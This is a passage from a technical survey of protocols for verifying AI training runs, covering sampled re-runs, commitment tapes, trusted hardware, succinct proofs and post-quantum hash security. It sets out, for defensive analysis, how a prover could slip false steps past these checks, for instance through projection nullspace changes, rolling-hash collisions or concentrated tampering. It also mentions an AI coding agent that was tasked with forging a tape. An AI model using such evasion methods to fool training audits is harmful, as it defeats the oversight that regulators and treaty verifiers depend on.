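The first term is the time spent copying, and the second is the time spent re-running from the last saved state, which is (N − 1)/2 steps back on average. If 1% of steps are challenged and copying takes a tenth as long as a step, it is best to save every four or five steps, and the extra time is about 4%. If copying takes as long as a step, the best interval is about 14 steps and the extra time is about 14%. The formula leaves out the time needed to hash each saved state.

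### A tape with one record per step

In Liu and Sharma's system, Witnesses, a recorder program runs beside the training code on the prover's machines and writes a short record of every step to a "tape". The recorder re-runs about 1% of the steps almost immediately, while their inputs are still in memory, so the system keeps no checkpoints for re-running. The outside verifier holds the starting state and the finished model, and it checks that the tape is consistent with both without re-running any steps.

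The tape opens with a single-use number for the run, the protocol's settings, and hashes of the starting state and the update function f. The prover exports f as a compiled program using standard PyTorch or JAX tools. In this form, f depends only on its declared inputs and cannot carry hidden information from step to step. The system also measures the program's size, because a large enough program could contain undeclared training data.

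For each step, the recorder then does the following:

1. Before the step, it records commitments to the weights, the optimizer state and the batch.
2. After the step, it records commitments to the new weights and the new optimizer state.
3. It hashes both entries with the previous record and the single-use number, and turns the result into a random-looking value between 0 and 1. If the value is 0.01 or less, it challenges the step.
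4. In a challenge, it runs f again on the old state and compares the results with the recorded ones. It compares the optimizer state in full, but the weights only through their commitment and one weight picked at random.
5. If the prover wants to release a checkpoint, it adds a cryptographic hash of all the weights and the values of a few random ones.

The commitments at the end of each step must match those at the start of the next. Each record also contains the hash of the record before it and a signature. The recorder uses each signing key once and derives the next key by hashing the old one, so someone who later steals a key cannot rewrite earlier records.

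If challenging a false step always exposes it, the sampling rule for segments also applies to single steps. With 1% of steps challenged, the recorder catches a run with 300 false steps about 95% of the time and a run with one false step 1% of the time. Liu and Sharma inserted, removed and swapped training text in runs challenged at this rate, and detection rates closely matched the theory. But they spread the changes evenly over each run, and a forger who packed the same text into five steps would escape 95% of the time.

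### Who vouches for the re-runs

The random draw that selects what to re-run depends on the prover's own record, which would normally let a forger retry until it got a draw it liked. Liu and Sharma prevent this by mixing a secret into the recorder's hash and changing the secret after each use, so the prover cannot compute a draw in advance. The verifier also registers one attempt for each single-use number and treats an abandoned run as a failure. Liu and Sharma say a forger would need about 100 full training runs to get past the 1% checks. That is true of a run with roughly 460 false steps, but a run with only one will almost always pass on the first attempt.

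This depends on the recorder, which runs on the prover's own hardware. In the working system, the recorder's core is an obfuscated program that hides its keys in its code, a technique called white-box cryptography. Liu and Sharma assume that the prover cannot imitate the program, extract its code or modify it unnoticed. To test this, they gave the software to an AI coding agent running the model Kimi K3 and asked it to produce a valid tape for a model trained on undeclared data. The agent failed after eight hours. They did not commission a professional audit, and they describe the obfuscation as a reasonable boundary, not a complete defence.

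The formal argument replaces the obfuscation with a zkVM, a virtual machine that produces a succinct proof of each program it runs. The proof would show that the recorder correctly did its light work on its inputs, such as hashing, but those inputs come from GPUs that the prover controls. Showing that a GPU ran f would require proving the training step itself, which is the heavy computation that Witnesses is meant to avoid.

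### Fingerprints and collision-resistant hashes

A fingerprint is a short value like a cryptographic hash, but it protects against less. It is computed using random numbers, and two different inputs are very unlikely to have the same fingerprint if they were chosen without knowledge of those numbers. This is enough to catch a copying error or a faulty chip. A collision-resistant hash must make it infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash, even for someone who knows exactly how the function works.

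*The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) describes a simple fingerprint that shows the difference. The computer multiplies each entry in a list by +1 or −1, chosen at random, and adds up the results. On average, the square of the total equals the sum of the squared entries. But someone who knows that the first two entries are both multiplied by +1 can raise the first by 1 and lower the second by 1 without changing the total.

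Keeping the random numbers secret helps only if the outputs don't reveal them. A linear sketch summarizes an input by multiplying it by a fixed matrix. In *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, Hardt and Woodruff (2012) proved that an adversary who sees the answers and chooses later inputs accordingly can make any such sketch fail at estimating a vector's Euclidean length.

Witnesses uses a different mixture of the two tools for each part of the training state.

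| Part of the state | Commitment | What it binds | Why an ordinary hash is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A projection, then a hash | The weights from step to step, and a finished model to the tape | Hashing every weight at every step is slow, and later checks may run on hardware that rounds differently |
| Batch | A cryptographic hash and a rolling hash | The exact data used, in a form that outsiders can search | A hash of a whole batch cannot show whether one passage is in it |
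| Optimizer state | Secret random multiplications and sums | The state that leaves one step to the state that enters the next | With Adam, this state is twice as large as the weights |

### The weights: a projection that the prover can see

To commit to a weight matrix θ with d columns, the recorder multiplies it by a fixed d × l matrix Q, where l is smaller than d, and hashes the product θQ. This reduces each row from d numbers to l, so if d is 1,000 and l is 10, the recorder hashes 1% as many numbers. Liu and Sharma call the commitment quasi-geometric because the projection keeps some information about where the weights lie, which a hash would destroy.

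A change δ to one row of weights leaves the projection unchanged if δQ = 0. Liu and Sharma prove that, because Q comes from random numbers, such a change must alter at least l + 1 weights in the row, or 11 in this example. The projection therefore exposes a forger who alters only a few weights, and the randomly picked weight in a challenge is more likely to catch one who alters many.

The proof gives only a weak guarantee against a forger who knows Q, which the tape makes public. The forger can choose 11 consecutive weights and solve 10 equations in 11 unknowns to find a change that leaves the projection, and therefore its hash, the same. The recorder catches this change only if it challenges the step and happens to pick one of the altered weights. With 100 million weights, the chance is 0.01 × 11/100,000,000, or about one in 900 million. Liu and Sharma's theorem for a whole run has to allow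 for this smallest change, so its guarantee stays close to zero even for hundreds of false steps. The 1% chance of detection per step applies to changes that disturb the projection, the optimizer state or nearly all the weights.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. Liu and Sharma took a trained model with 100 million weights and tried to change its answers on chosen texts while preserving its answers on others, restricting every update to directions that Q maps to zero. The projection still detected every altered model they report, at a tolerance of one part in 100,000. In exact arithmetic such changes would not affect the projection, so the test probably picked up rounding errors, which a more careful forger might correct. Liu and Sharma claim only that their scheme resists "trivial offline nullspace attacks". In another test, they altered selected parts of a model at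 random, and the changes that the projection missed had almost no effect on the model's predictions.

Changing a finished model after the run would also fail because the tape contains a cryptographic hash of every released checkpoint. The projection's weakness affects the steps between those checkpoints.

Rounding may also cause an honest step to fail a challenge, and the proofs do not rule this out because they assume exact arithmetic. The published algorithm hashes the projection, so even a small rounding difference causes a mismatch. The experiments instead compare the projections directly and tolerate small differences. To save memory, the recorder also recovers a challenged step's old weights by subtracting the update from the new weights, which does not always restore the original bits.

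### The data: one hash to bind, another to search

The recorder mixes its secret into each batch and hashes the result with BLAKE3, a fast cryptographic hash function. This ties the batch to the tape and makes the draw depend on the data. This is the only per-step commitment that applies a collision-resistant hash to everything it commits to.

The second value is a rolling hash, of a kind that Richard Karp and Michael Rabin introduced for searching text. It covers every run of L consecutive tokens in the batch. For tokens d₁ to d_L, a base a and a large prime p, it is

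d₁·aᴸ⁻¹ + d₂·aᴸ⁻² + … + d_L (mod p).

Suppose L = 3, a = 10 and p = 97, and the tokens are 3, 1, 4, 1. The first window gives 314, which has a remainder of 23 when divided by 97. To move along one token, the computer drops the 3, multiplies by 10 and adds the 1, which gives 141 and a remainder of 44. Each move takes the same small amount of work however long the window is. An outsider with a copyrighted passage or a test question can calculate its rolling hashes and look for them on the tape without seeing the rest of the data.

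Collisions in the rolling hash are easy to construct. In the example, the tokens 0, 2, 3 also give 23, because 314 and 23 differ by a multiple of 97. A larger prime makes accidental matches rare, but deliberate ones are just as easy to construct, and Liu and Sharma state no collision bound for this hash. A forger could use a collision to suggest that it trained on a short passage it never used. Hiding a passage doesn't require a collision, since changing one token in every window prevents a match. If a passage's hashes are missing from the tape, a verifier can conclude only that the prover did not use that exact wording.

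### The optimizer state: a fingerprint with secret keys

The recorder treats each number in the optimizer state as an integer, scrambles it with random numbers and adds up the results, keeping only the last 32 bits. As with the exact sums in CertiSum, the order of addition doesn't affect the total, so GPU threads can compute it in parallel.

Liu and Sharma prove that one round of the calculation gives two different states the same result with probability at most one half. The scrambling multiplies each entry by a random odd number. Where the two states differ, the scrambled difference can take at least two equally likely values, and the other entries can cancel at most one of them. The recorder runs T rounds with fresh random numbers, which lowers the limit to 2⁻ᵀ, or less than one in a million for 20 rounds.

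This bound holds only if the prover does not know the random numbers, because a prover who knew them could alter two entries so that the changes cancel. The recorder therefore hides the numbers and discards them after use, which is possible because nobody has to recompute the value later. But the calculation runs on the prover's GPU, and Liu and Sharma's threat model gives the prover control over the training program's memory. The numbers have to pass through that memory, so the guarantee depends on the obfuscation that hides them. A challenge avoids this problem because it compares the whole optimizer state.

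### Hashing every tensor in parallel

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary cryptographic hashes throughout. Its system, AFTune, is for clients who pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model whose weights they are not allowed to see. The provider does the re-running inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. The client therefore has to trust the processor's maker, whereas the verifier in Witnesses has to trust obfuscated software.

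To hash a tensor (an array of numbers, such as a weight matrix), AFTune flattens it and cuts it into chunks of 1,024 to 4,096 numbers. The GPU hashes all the chunks at once with BLAKE3 or SHA-256, and the CPU then joins the chunk hashes and hashes the result. For a matrix of 100 million weights in 16-bit format, the CPU handles about 0.8 megabytes of hashes instead of 200 megabytes of weights. As with a Merkle tree, a forger who knows the method would still need to find a hash collision to substitute a different tensor.

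The trusted environment in the tests had only 16 gigabytes of memory, too little for the larger models. AFTune therefore divides training by layer as well as by step, and each re-run covers 2 to 16 layers for 4 to 16 steps. At every step, the provider hashes the values that pass between neighbouring groups of layers, in both the forward and backward passes. It hashes the weights and optimizer state only at the end of each group of steps.

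The table gives the time that each system added to training.

| System and model | Weights | How often it commits to the weights | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses, GPT-style language model | 2 billion | Every step | Up to 19% |
| AFTune, ViT-Large (images) | 0.3 billion | Every 4–16 steps | 26–71% |
| AFTune, DINOv2-Giant (images) | 1.1 billion | Every 4–16 steps | 25–83% |
| AFTune, Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | Every 4–16 steps | 18–36% |
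| AFTune, Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | Every 4–16 steps | 11–28% |

The figures are not directly comparable. Liu and Sharma trained from scratch on two GPUs, and their figure includes re-running 1% of the steps. Their system also used up to 11% more GPU memory. It saves time by copying the optimizer state while the GPUs exchange data, and it waits for the copy to finish only if it challenges the step. The remaining slowdown comes mainly from these copies and from writing the tape. Their largest model has less than a hundredth as many weights as the models that Shavit projects for regulated training.

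AFTune's figures exclude the re-runs and come from plain gradient descent, which keeps much less optimizer state than Adam. With AdamW, a common variant of Adam, the overhead rose from 21% to 33% for Llama and from 31% to 66% for ViT-Large. Hashing usually accounted for most of the added time, because the GPU stops training until the hashing finishes. The relative overhead fell as the models grew, and larger groups of layers and steps lowered it further.

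Dividing the run by layer also affects how likely a random sample is to catch tampering. If the provider poisons some of the data, only the groups of layers that read the data contain a false computation, since the later layers correctly process what they receive. Jin and colleagues calculate that, if the provider poisons 10% of the samples in the Llama test, re-running a random 20% of the pieces catches it 36% of the time. Re-running half as many pieces, all from the first layers, catches it 98% of the time. The smaller sample does better because it includes most of the pieces that read data. But a provider who knew before committing that the checks would favor the first layers could tamper with later layers instead.

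When AFTune compares a re-run with the stored tensors, it allows a small relative error because the trusted environment rounds differently from the GPU. Jin and colleagues searched for the smallest weight change that would plant a backdoor or flip one answer, and found it was orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors. They tested a single change but not small changes repeated in every group of steps, the kind of attack that got past a check on the distance between weights in *OVIG*'s experiments.

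## What the verifier must compute, store and be shown

Fast hashing reduces the computation needed to commit to a large run, but the prover still has to store checkpoints, and the verifier still has to repeat part of the training, usually with access to the model. All of these burdens grow with the size of the model.

### A run with a trillion weights

Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion weights, using Adam and 32-bit numbers, in a run of 10²⁶ operations. The weights take up 4 terabytes and Adam's two running averages another 8, so each checkpoint is 12 terabytes. A thousand checkpoints, spaced evenly through the run, fill 12 petabytes.

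If the verifier re-runs 3% of the segments, it repeats 30 of them, which takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations. By Shavit's figures, that is slightly more than PaLM's entire training took. A single H100 performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need 95 years, or about 830,000 hours.

Storage can cost more than the re-runs. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026), which proposes a way to prove large runs cryptographically, assumes $2 for an hour of GPU time and about $50,000 a year for 81 terabytes of fast storage. At those prices, the 30 re-runs cost about $1.7 million, while keeping 12 petabytes for a year costs $7.4 million. If training repeats bit for bit, the prover can keep every third checkpoint and recompute the others on request. It then repeats, on average, one extra segment for each segment drawn, which adds $1.7 million but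 cuts the storage bill to $2.5 million.

The verifier also needs enough hardware to hold the model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one checkpoint fills 150 of them. The gradients take up another 4 terabytes, raising the total to 200 H100s before counting the intermediate values of the calculation. A developer with 11,600 H100s would finish the run in about 100 days. A verifier with 200 would need almost six days to re-run each segment and nearly six months for all 30. To match the developer's results bit for bit, the verifier may need a cluster laid out like the developer's, unless the developer trained with software such as RepOps or CertiSum.

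Exact matching is also difficult at this scale because chips occasionally compute a wrong value without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of one event per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, so the example run of 28 million GPU-hours would contain 280 to 2,800 events. If each one changed the weights, about a quarter of honest segments would fail an exact comparison at the lower rate, and nearly all would at the higher rate. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list telling these faults apart from deliberate changes as an open problem.

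### What each protocol demands

The figures below come from the experiments and worked examples in earlier sections, all on models far smaller than the one above.

| Protocol | Training repeated | What the prover stores | What the verifier needs | What the verifier sees | Cheating it catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning (Jia and colleagues) | 13% in the worked example | Every checkpoint | GPUs able to train the model | Weights, and over time most of the data | Invented updates above a fixed threshold |
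| Seeded data order (Choi and colleagues) | About 1.3%, plus any segments re-run | Every checkpoint | GPUs able to train the model | All weights and data | Spliced or interpolated runs, and skipped data |
| Rounding log (Srivastava and colleagues) | 100% | Checkpoints and a log of every step | GPUs able to train the model | All weights and data | Any false step |
| OVIG | 5% by each of five members | Every checkpoint until the audit | Several types of GPU | Public data, and the drawn weights | Drawn segments that change the gradient |
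| SciCheck (Nguyen and colleagues) | 1.5–12%, plus a reference run | One epoch, plus the drawn segments | GPUs able to train the model | The data and the drawn weights | Runs with a large fabricated share |
| Witnesses (Liu and Sharma) | 1%, on the prover's machines | A tape of commitments | No GPUs for re-running | Starting and finished weights, and hashes of the data | Changes spread over hundreds of steps |
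| AFTune (Jin and colleagues) | 10–20% in the worked example | Values at the edges of each piece | A trusted execution environment | The verdict | False calculations in the sampled pieces |

Shorter segments reduce the number of steps to repeat, but the members must load states and check Merkle paths for each segment they open. *OVIG* estimates that this extra work raises the overhead of a 5% audit from 14% to 29% if segments shrink from 2,000 steps to 100. With single-step segments, the whole job takes 16.5 times as much computation as unverified training. In the trillion-weight example, loading one 12-terabyte state over a link of 100 gigabits a second would take 16 minutes.

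### Choosing better what to re-run

A verifier that re-runs 30 random segments out of 1,000 has a 96% chance of catching a run in which a tenth of the segments are fabricated. The chance falls to 26% if 1% are fabricated, and to 3% if the developer altered a single step.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, try to improve these odds by looking first at steps that seem unusual. Their system covers LoRA fine-tuning, which freezes a model's original weights and trains two small matrices for each large one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 pair has 0.4% as many numbers to train.

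At every step, the provider reports the loss and the length of the update, and commits to both before the auditor draws the steps to check. The auditor then scores each step by how far its update length and its change in loss since the previous step are from their medians. It draws some of its checks from the highest-scoring steps and the rest from all the remaining steps. A high score does not count as evidence of cheating, so the auditor still has to re-run the step and compare the result.

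Suppose five of 200 steps are false and the auditor can check ten. Drawing all ten uniformly at random gives a 23% chance of catching at least one false step. If the auditor instead draws five from the 20 highest-scoring steps and five from the 195 steps that remain, the chance rises to 65% when three of the false steps are among those 20. It falls to 12% when none are, because the first five checks can't catch a false step.

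In the experiments, targeting high-scoring steps shortened some audits and lengthened others. Over three runs of 200 steps on a 7-billion-weight model, the high-scoring group contained 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. Xia and colleagues then calculated how many checks would give a 90% chance of picking a false step, and timed audits of that size on a 1.5-billion-weight model. Targeting cut the median time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates. When skipped updates fell outside the high-scoring group, the targeted audit took 38% longer than a uniform one.

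These savings assume the auditor knows how many false steps there are and how they score, which it would not in practice. The provider also writes the reports, so a careful cheat could submit smooth, ordinary numbers, and the auditor would expose a false report only by re-running that step. Checking a single step also means re-running every step since the last checkpoint, so halving the number of checks does not always halve the work.

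Bisection would find even a single altered step, but only if a second party has already repeated all 10²⁶ operations.

### Sampling inside a step

A verifier might also check part of a step instead of repeating all of it. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, do this for finished models. Each unit j in a neural network has a value, called its activation, that depends on the units feeding into it:

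aⱼ = φ(Σᵢ wᵢⱼ · aᵢ)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight on the connection from unit i, and φ is a fixed function. The server runs the model and commits to all the activations with a Merkle tree. The client picks one output unit at random, asks the server to open that unit's activation and those of the units feeding into it, and checks that the equation holds with the correct weights. It then picks one of those feeding units at random and repeats the check, continuing back to the input.

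Checking isolated units at random works less well than following a path back from the output. When Anchuri and colleagues compared different models, the discrepancies mostly appeared in late layers, so a check in an early layer would usually pass. A path back from the output always includes the late layers, and it ends at the input, which the server cannot change.

In experiments on ResNet-18 and Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, the test detected every model that behaved very differently from the right one. Attempts to forge a plausible set of activations by reconstructing them also failed. The server's extra work took milliseconds, whereas succinct proofs take minutes, but the messages were somewhat larger.

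Checking random paths through the network could let the verifier work without a training cluster. In a network of 100 layers with 10,000 fully connected units each, one path uses about a million of the 10 billion weights. But random sampling can miss small changes within a training step too. If the server changed one unit in one layer, a random path would pass through it only once in 10,000 tries on average. Anchuri and colleagues claim protection only against a server that used a substantially different model.

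They also do not cover training. A training step has a backward pass as well as a forward one, and each entry of the gradient is a sum over every token in the batch. Fully checking one entry therefore requires reading far more data than checking one activation.

### Making cheating unprofitable

A verifier that cannot catch every cheat can still try to make cheating unprofitable. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) build a protocol that requires only that a prover cannot gain by skipping work, a property they call incentive security. It does not aim to detect every attack.

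A simplified version of the arithmetic shows why a few checks can be enough. Suppose honest training costs C. The prover receives a payment P, and it loses both the payment and a deposit L if the verifier catches it. A prover that skips a share s of the run saves s·C. If the verifier re-runs one random segment, it catches this prover with probability s. Skipping work therefore loses money on average when

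s·(P + L) > s·C, or P + L > C.

The share s cancels, so the same condition deters both small and large cheats. At $2 an hour, the 10²⁶-operation run costs about $56 million. A contractor paid $60 million who skips 1% of it saves $560,000. The contractor's expected loss is $600,000 if the verifier re-runs one segment, which is more than the saving, and nearly $16 million if it re-runs 30. Protocols need some margin in practice, because a few false segments may pass and some provers will gamble.

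Zhao and colleagues prove that in their protocol, the share of training that the verifier repeats shrinks in proportion to 1/E for a run of E epochs with a deposit comparable to the payment, or (log E)/E without a deposit. In proof-of-learning, the share stays the same however long the run is. Their prover also sends far less data than in proof-of-learning, because it doesn't send a copy of the weights for every epoch.

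The protocol assigns the random seeds in advance, which lets the verifier reject the small discrepancies that the published spoofs exploited. Including the prover's identity in the seeds also stops one prover from submitting another's run. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that different machines may still round differently, and suggest training in high precision and setting a very tight tolerance.

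Verifiers such as OVIG's committee members may be tempted to skip the work when nearly all provers are honest, a problem known as the verifier's dilemma. Zhao and colleagues address this with a capture-the-flag protocol, designed to keep checking worthwhile even when every prover is honest.

All of this suits a paid worker, whose gain from cheating is the saved computing time. As with OVIG's deposits, the penalty must be far larger when a single altered segment is valuable in itself. At a 3% chance of detection, it must exceed 32 times the benefit. A state that wants a banned capability may value it above any deposit it would agree to post, and no court could collect the money.

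For treaties, Cankaya relies on exposure as the penalty, which works best against violations that a state must repeat. If a state alters 20 segments and each alteration has a 3% chance of detection, the chance of exposure is 46%. A state that needs to alter only one segment has a 97% chance of escaping detection.

### Succinct proofs of training

Succinct proofs would catch even a single false step and can also hide the weights and data from the verifier. So far they have been limited to small models or small parts of training because the prover needs so many computing resources to produce them.

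zkDL (2023), an early system, handled image networks with tens of millions of weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kaizen (2024) then proved the training of deep networks, including the optimizer's rules. Later systems handled language models by proving less of the training. VeriLoRA (2026) takes about 250 seconds on an A100 to prove one step of LoRA fine-tuning on models of up to 13 billion weights. At that speed, proving a fine-tuning job of 1,000 steps would take almost three days.

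Akgül and colleagues report that their own LoRA system does better, taking 17 to 31 seconds to prove each step on 2,048 tokens. The system folds the proofs of all the steps into one of 4 to 6 megabytes, which a verifier can check in under 0.2 seconds. It approximates some operations to make them easier to prove, and this raises the model's perplexity (a measure of its prediction error) by 2–3%. The preprint also discusses Wi-Fi sensing and other unrelated subjects at length, so these results need independent confirmation.

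These systems face two obstacles at the scale of full training runs. The first is overhead. Anchuri and colleagues put the usual overhead of a SNARK at 1,000 times the original computation or more. For training at the largest scale, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote an estimate by Baker and colleagues of about 500,000 times, at which a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion to prove. The second is that most proof systems use exact whole-number arithmetic, so the developer has to convert the model first, and the proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one the GPUs performed.

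Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose avoiding both by combining succinct proofs with sampling. The developer makes its training deterministic and commits in advance to the data, the starting weights and a private description of the training step. During the run, the GPUs hash six arrays of intermediate values per layer, and devices on the network cables hash the traffic between machines. When the auditor challenges a step, the developer repeats it on its own GPUs and feeds the intermediate values into a zkVM. The zkVM checks that these values match the earlier commitments, then recomputes a random sample of entries in each matrix, using the GPU's rounding rules, rather than repeating the whole step.

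With 4,605 sampled entries per matrix, an error in at least 1% of the entries would go undetected about once in 10²⁰ attempts. Sampling accounts for nearly all of the saving. For Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights, a sampled proof of one full training step would take 1,024 GPUs an estimated seven hours and cost about $14,000. The finished proof would be about 200 kilobytes. Without sampling, the same proof would occupy those GPUs for about 170 years, based on a count of elementary operations.

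| Item, for a $100 million run | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Making training deterministic | $1.6–8.2 million |
| Hashing intermediate values | $0.5–1.5 million |
| Proofs for a mixed set of challenges | About $0.3 million |
| Storing recent weights (81 terabytes) | About $50,000 a year |

Only the slowdown from making training deterministic has been measured, using a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s. It was 1.6% for sequences of 2,048 tokens and 8.2% for sequences of 8,192. The slowdown would be larger for developers who also split each layer across several GPUs, because the existing deterministic settings lose 64% to 89% of the bandwidth and nobody has yet written a new communication routine for that case.

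The proving estimate also covers only 2,048 tokens, while a training step averages the gradient over many pieces of that size. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the whole run at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and take 100,000 steps as their example. At roughly six operations per weight per token, each step would process about 76,000 such pieces. Proving the full gradient would therefore take much more computation. An auditor could also sample the pieces, but would then usually miss tampering confined to a few of them.

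The same limit applies to the choice of steps. The mixed set of challenges contains ten full-step proofs for 100,000 steps, so a single altered step has a one in 10,000 chance of being checked in full. The set also contains just over 10,000 other challenges, but each covers only one operation or a few layers. A succinct proof is as likely as a re-run to miss a step that nobody challenges.

A rule on total computation is much easier to enforce. A developer that secretly trains on twice the declared data would be using undeclared examples in half its steps, so seven random checks of the inputs would catch it 99% of the time. Undeclared extra steps would show up in the count of messages on the network. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the proving cost of such a check at $15,000 to $25,000.

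They expect a working prototype in about 36 months, but nobody has yet produced a proof of a language model's backward pass in the GPU's own arithmetic, even for a model with only a million weights. They consider this the riskiest part of the work and say that failure would force them to redesign the protocol. The design also excludes reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models, which activate only a fraction of their weights for each token. Several of the largest current models use mixture-of-experts, including Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights.

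### What confidentiality costs

Anyone who re-runs a segment holds a complete copy of the model as it was at that point. In the trillion-weight example, 30 random segments have a 96% chance of including one from the last tenth of the run, which would give the verifier a nearly finished model. The verifier would also receive 3% of the training data, or about 500 billion tokens if every token uses all the weights.

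OVIG offers no privacy during audits, and Xia and colleagues assume that the auditor may inspect the model, the checkpoints and the batches. That is reasonable when the customer owns the data and will own the model, but a developer has far more to lose by showing them to a regulator or a rival.

Trusted hardware, as in AFTune, is one way to limit the exposure, but AFTune's tests used 16 gigabytes of protected memory, less than 1/700 the size of the example's checkpoint.

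Cankaya's isolated clusters avoid relying on one manufacturer, but they multiply the work. If three clusters each repeat the same 3% of the training, together they re-run the equivalent of 9%. Each cluster needs at least 200 H100s, so the three need at least 600, about 5% of the developer's 11,600. Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Clusters of that size would still need nearly six months to re-run the 30 segments.

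Isolating the verifier's machines inside the cluster takes further equipment. They handle the weights directly, so Cankaya treats a leak of even a few bits as serious. A malicious device could hide a message in the timing or the light of its outgoing signals, so he has the prover convert each signal from light to electricity and back, and release it at randomized times. A device could also leak one bit by deliberately returning a wrong answer, so the two sides would agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

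Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for these clusters, since the prover could do all the work on its own machines. Cankaya keeps the proofs as a second plan for when the technology matures.

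## How much quantum resilience is gained by avoiding SNARKs

Hashing checkpoints and re-running segments looks safer in the long run than many succinct proofs because it uses no elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. But in a working protocol, the prover also signs its record, a service timestamps it, files are encrypted in transit, and in some designs a chip produces an attestation of what it ran. The quantum resistance of each part has to be assessed separately.

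| Part of the protocol | What its security rests on | Best known quantum attack | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash | Collision search, about 2⁸⁵ queries with an enormous memory | Safe with 256-bit hashes or longer |
| Random draw by the verifier | Only that the draw is random | None | No change |
| Re-running a segment | Nothing | None | No change |
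| Signature on the record | Elliptic curves or factoring | Shor's algorithm | Replace |
| Timestamp | Usually a signature | Shor's algorithm | Replace with a hash-based one |
| Encryption to the verifier | Elliptic curves or factoring | Shor's algorithm, even on old copies | Replace before sending anything |
| Chip attestation | A signing key inside the chip | Shor's algorithm | May need new hardware |

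### Preimages and collisions

Finding a preimage, an input that produces a given SHA-256 hash, takes about 2¹²⁸ steps even with Grover's algorithm on a quantum computer. An ordinary computer can find a collision, any two inputs with the same hash, in only about 2¹²⁸ attempts because each new input can match any earlier one.

Brassard, Høyer and Tapp found a quantum method in the 1990s that makes fewer queries. The attacker hashes about 2⁸⁵ inputs and stores the results in a table, then uses Grover's algorithm to look for another input whose hash is in the table. A random input matches with probability 2⁸⁵/2²⁵⁶, or 2⁻¹⁷¹, so the search takes about √2¹⁷¹ steps, which is again about 2⁸⁵. A smaller table would lengthen the search, and a larger one would take longer to fill.

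This attack is much less threatening than its 2⁸⁵ steps would imply, because it needs so much memory. A table of 2⁸⁵ hashes fills about 10²⁷ bytes, and the quantum computer has to look up all the entries in superposition. Somebody who could build that much hardware would do better to put an ordinary processor beside each entry. Together the processors would make 2¹²⁸ attempts after about 2⁴³ hashes each, which takes a few hours at a billion hashes a second. The quantum search has to run its 2⁸⁵ steps one after another, which would take more than a trillion years at a microsecond per step.

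Allowing one microsecond per SHA-256 calculation is generous to the attacker. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026) gives a microsecond as the usual assumption for a single cycle of quantum error correction, and a SHA-256 calculation would take many cycles. The paper's table of attacks lists about 2⁸⁵ iterations for a SHA-256 preimage, but that number fits a collision search.

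The commitment's binding depends on the hash's collision resistance, because the prover creates the commitment and can prepare both inputs in advance. Suppose a forger splices two runs, the first ending honestly at checkpoint C5 and the second starting honestly from a different checkpoint, C5′, so that the only false step is the jump between them. The forger arranges for both checkpoints to have the same hash, then opens C5 if the verifier draws the segment before the join and C5′ if it draws the segment after. Either re-run succeeds, so a single collision hides the jump unless the verifier draws both segments and compares the two files.

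A prover who decides to cheat after publishing an honest root must find a second preimage, because one of the inputs is already fixed. In a run with 10,001 checkpoints, the prover can match any one of 10,001 hashes, which reduces the work for Grover's algorithm from 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2¹²¹. Including each checkpoint's position in its hash removes that small advantage.

A cautious prover could use SHA-384, for which the method of Brassard, Høyer and Tapp would take about 2¹²⁸ queries. The path to one checkpoint among 10,001 would grow from 448 to 672 bytes. Shortening the hash would be much worse, because ordinary computers can find collisions in a 128-bit hash with about 2⁶⁴ attempts. The weight projections and rolling hashes in Witnesses are weaker still, even against ordinary computers.

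### Why quantum provers call for a collapsing hash

Collision resistance alone does not guarantee that a quantum prover is bound to its commitment. In the usual security argument, the prover is stopped just after it commits, asked to open a checkpoint, then rewound to the same point and asked again. If it can give two different answers, it has produced a collision, which should be infeasible. A quantum prover cannot be rewound like this, because reading its first answer disturbs its internal state. It might hold a superposition of many checkpoints that share one hash, wait for the verifier to draw a segment, and then steer the superposition towards a checkpoint that suits that segment. It would then have chosen its checkpoint after committing, without producing a collision, because it would only ever read out one checkpoint.

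*From the Hardness of Detecting Superpositions to Cryptography* (2022) recounts that Unruh pointed out this gap could break a well-known commitment scheme that Halevi and Micali built from collision-resistant hashes. He showed that a stronger property, called collapsing, restores security. A hash function is collapsing if no efficient test can tell whether somebody has measured a superposition of inputs that all have the same hash, which would reduce it to a single input. A prover that could steer the superposition would have such a test, so a collapsing hash leaves it with no more freedom than a single fixed file would.

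*Post-Quantum Succinct Arguments* (2021) proves that a Merkle tree is collapsing if its hash function is. The evidence that standard hash functions are collapsing is conditional. According to *A Review of Quantum and Hybrid Quantum / Classical Blockchain Protocols* (2019), Unruh proved that an idealized random function is collapsing, and that SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256, is collapsing if its compression function is. Czajkowski and colleagues proved a similar result, under certain conditions, for the construction behind SHA-3. Nobody has proved that SHA-256 itself is collapsing, or even that it is collision-resistant.

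### Why the detection rate does not change

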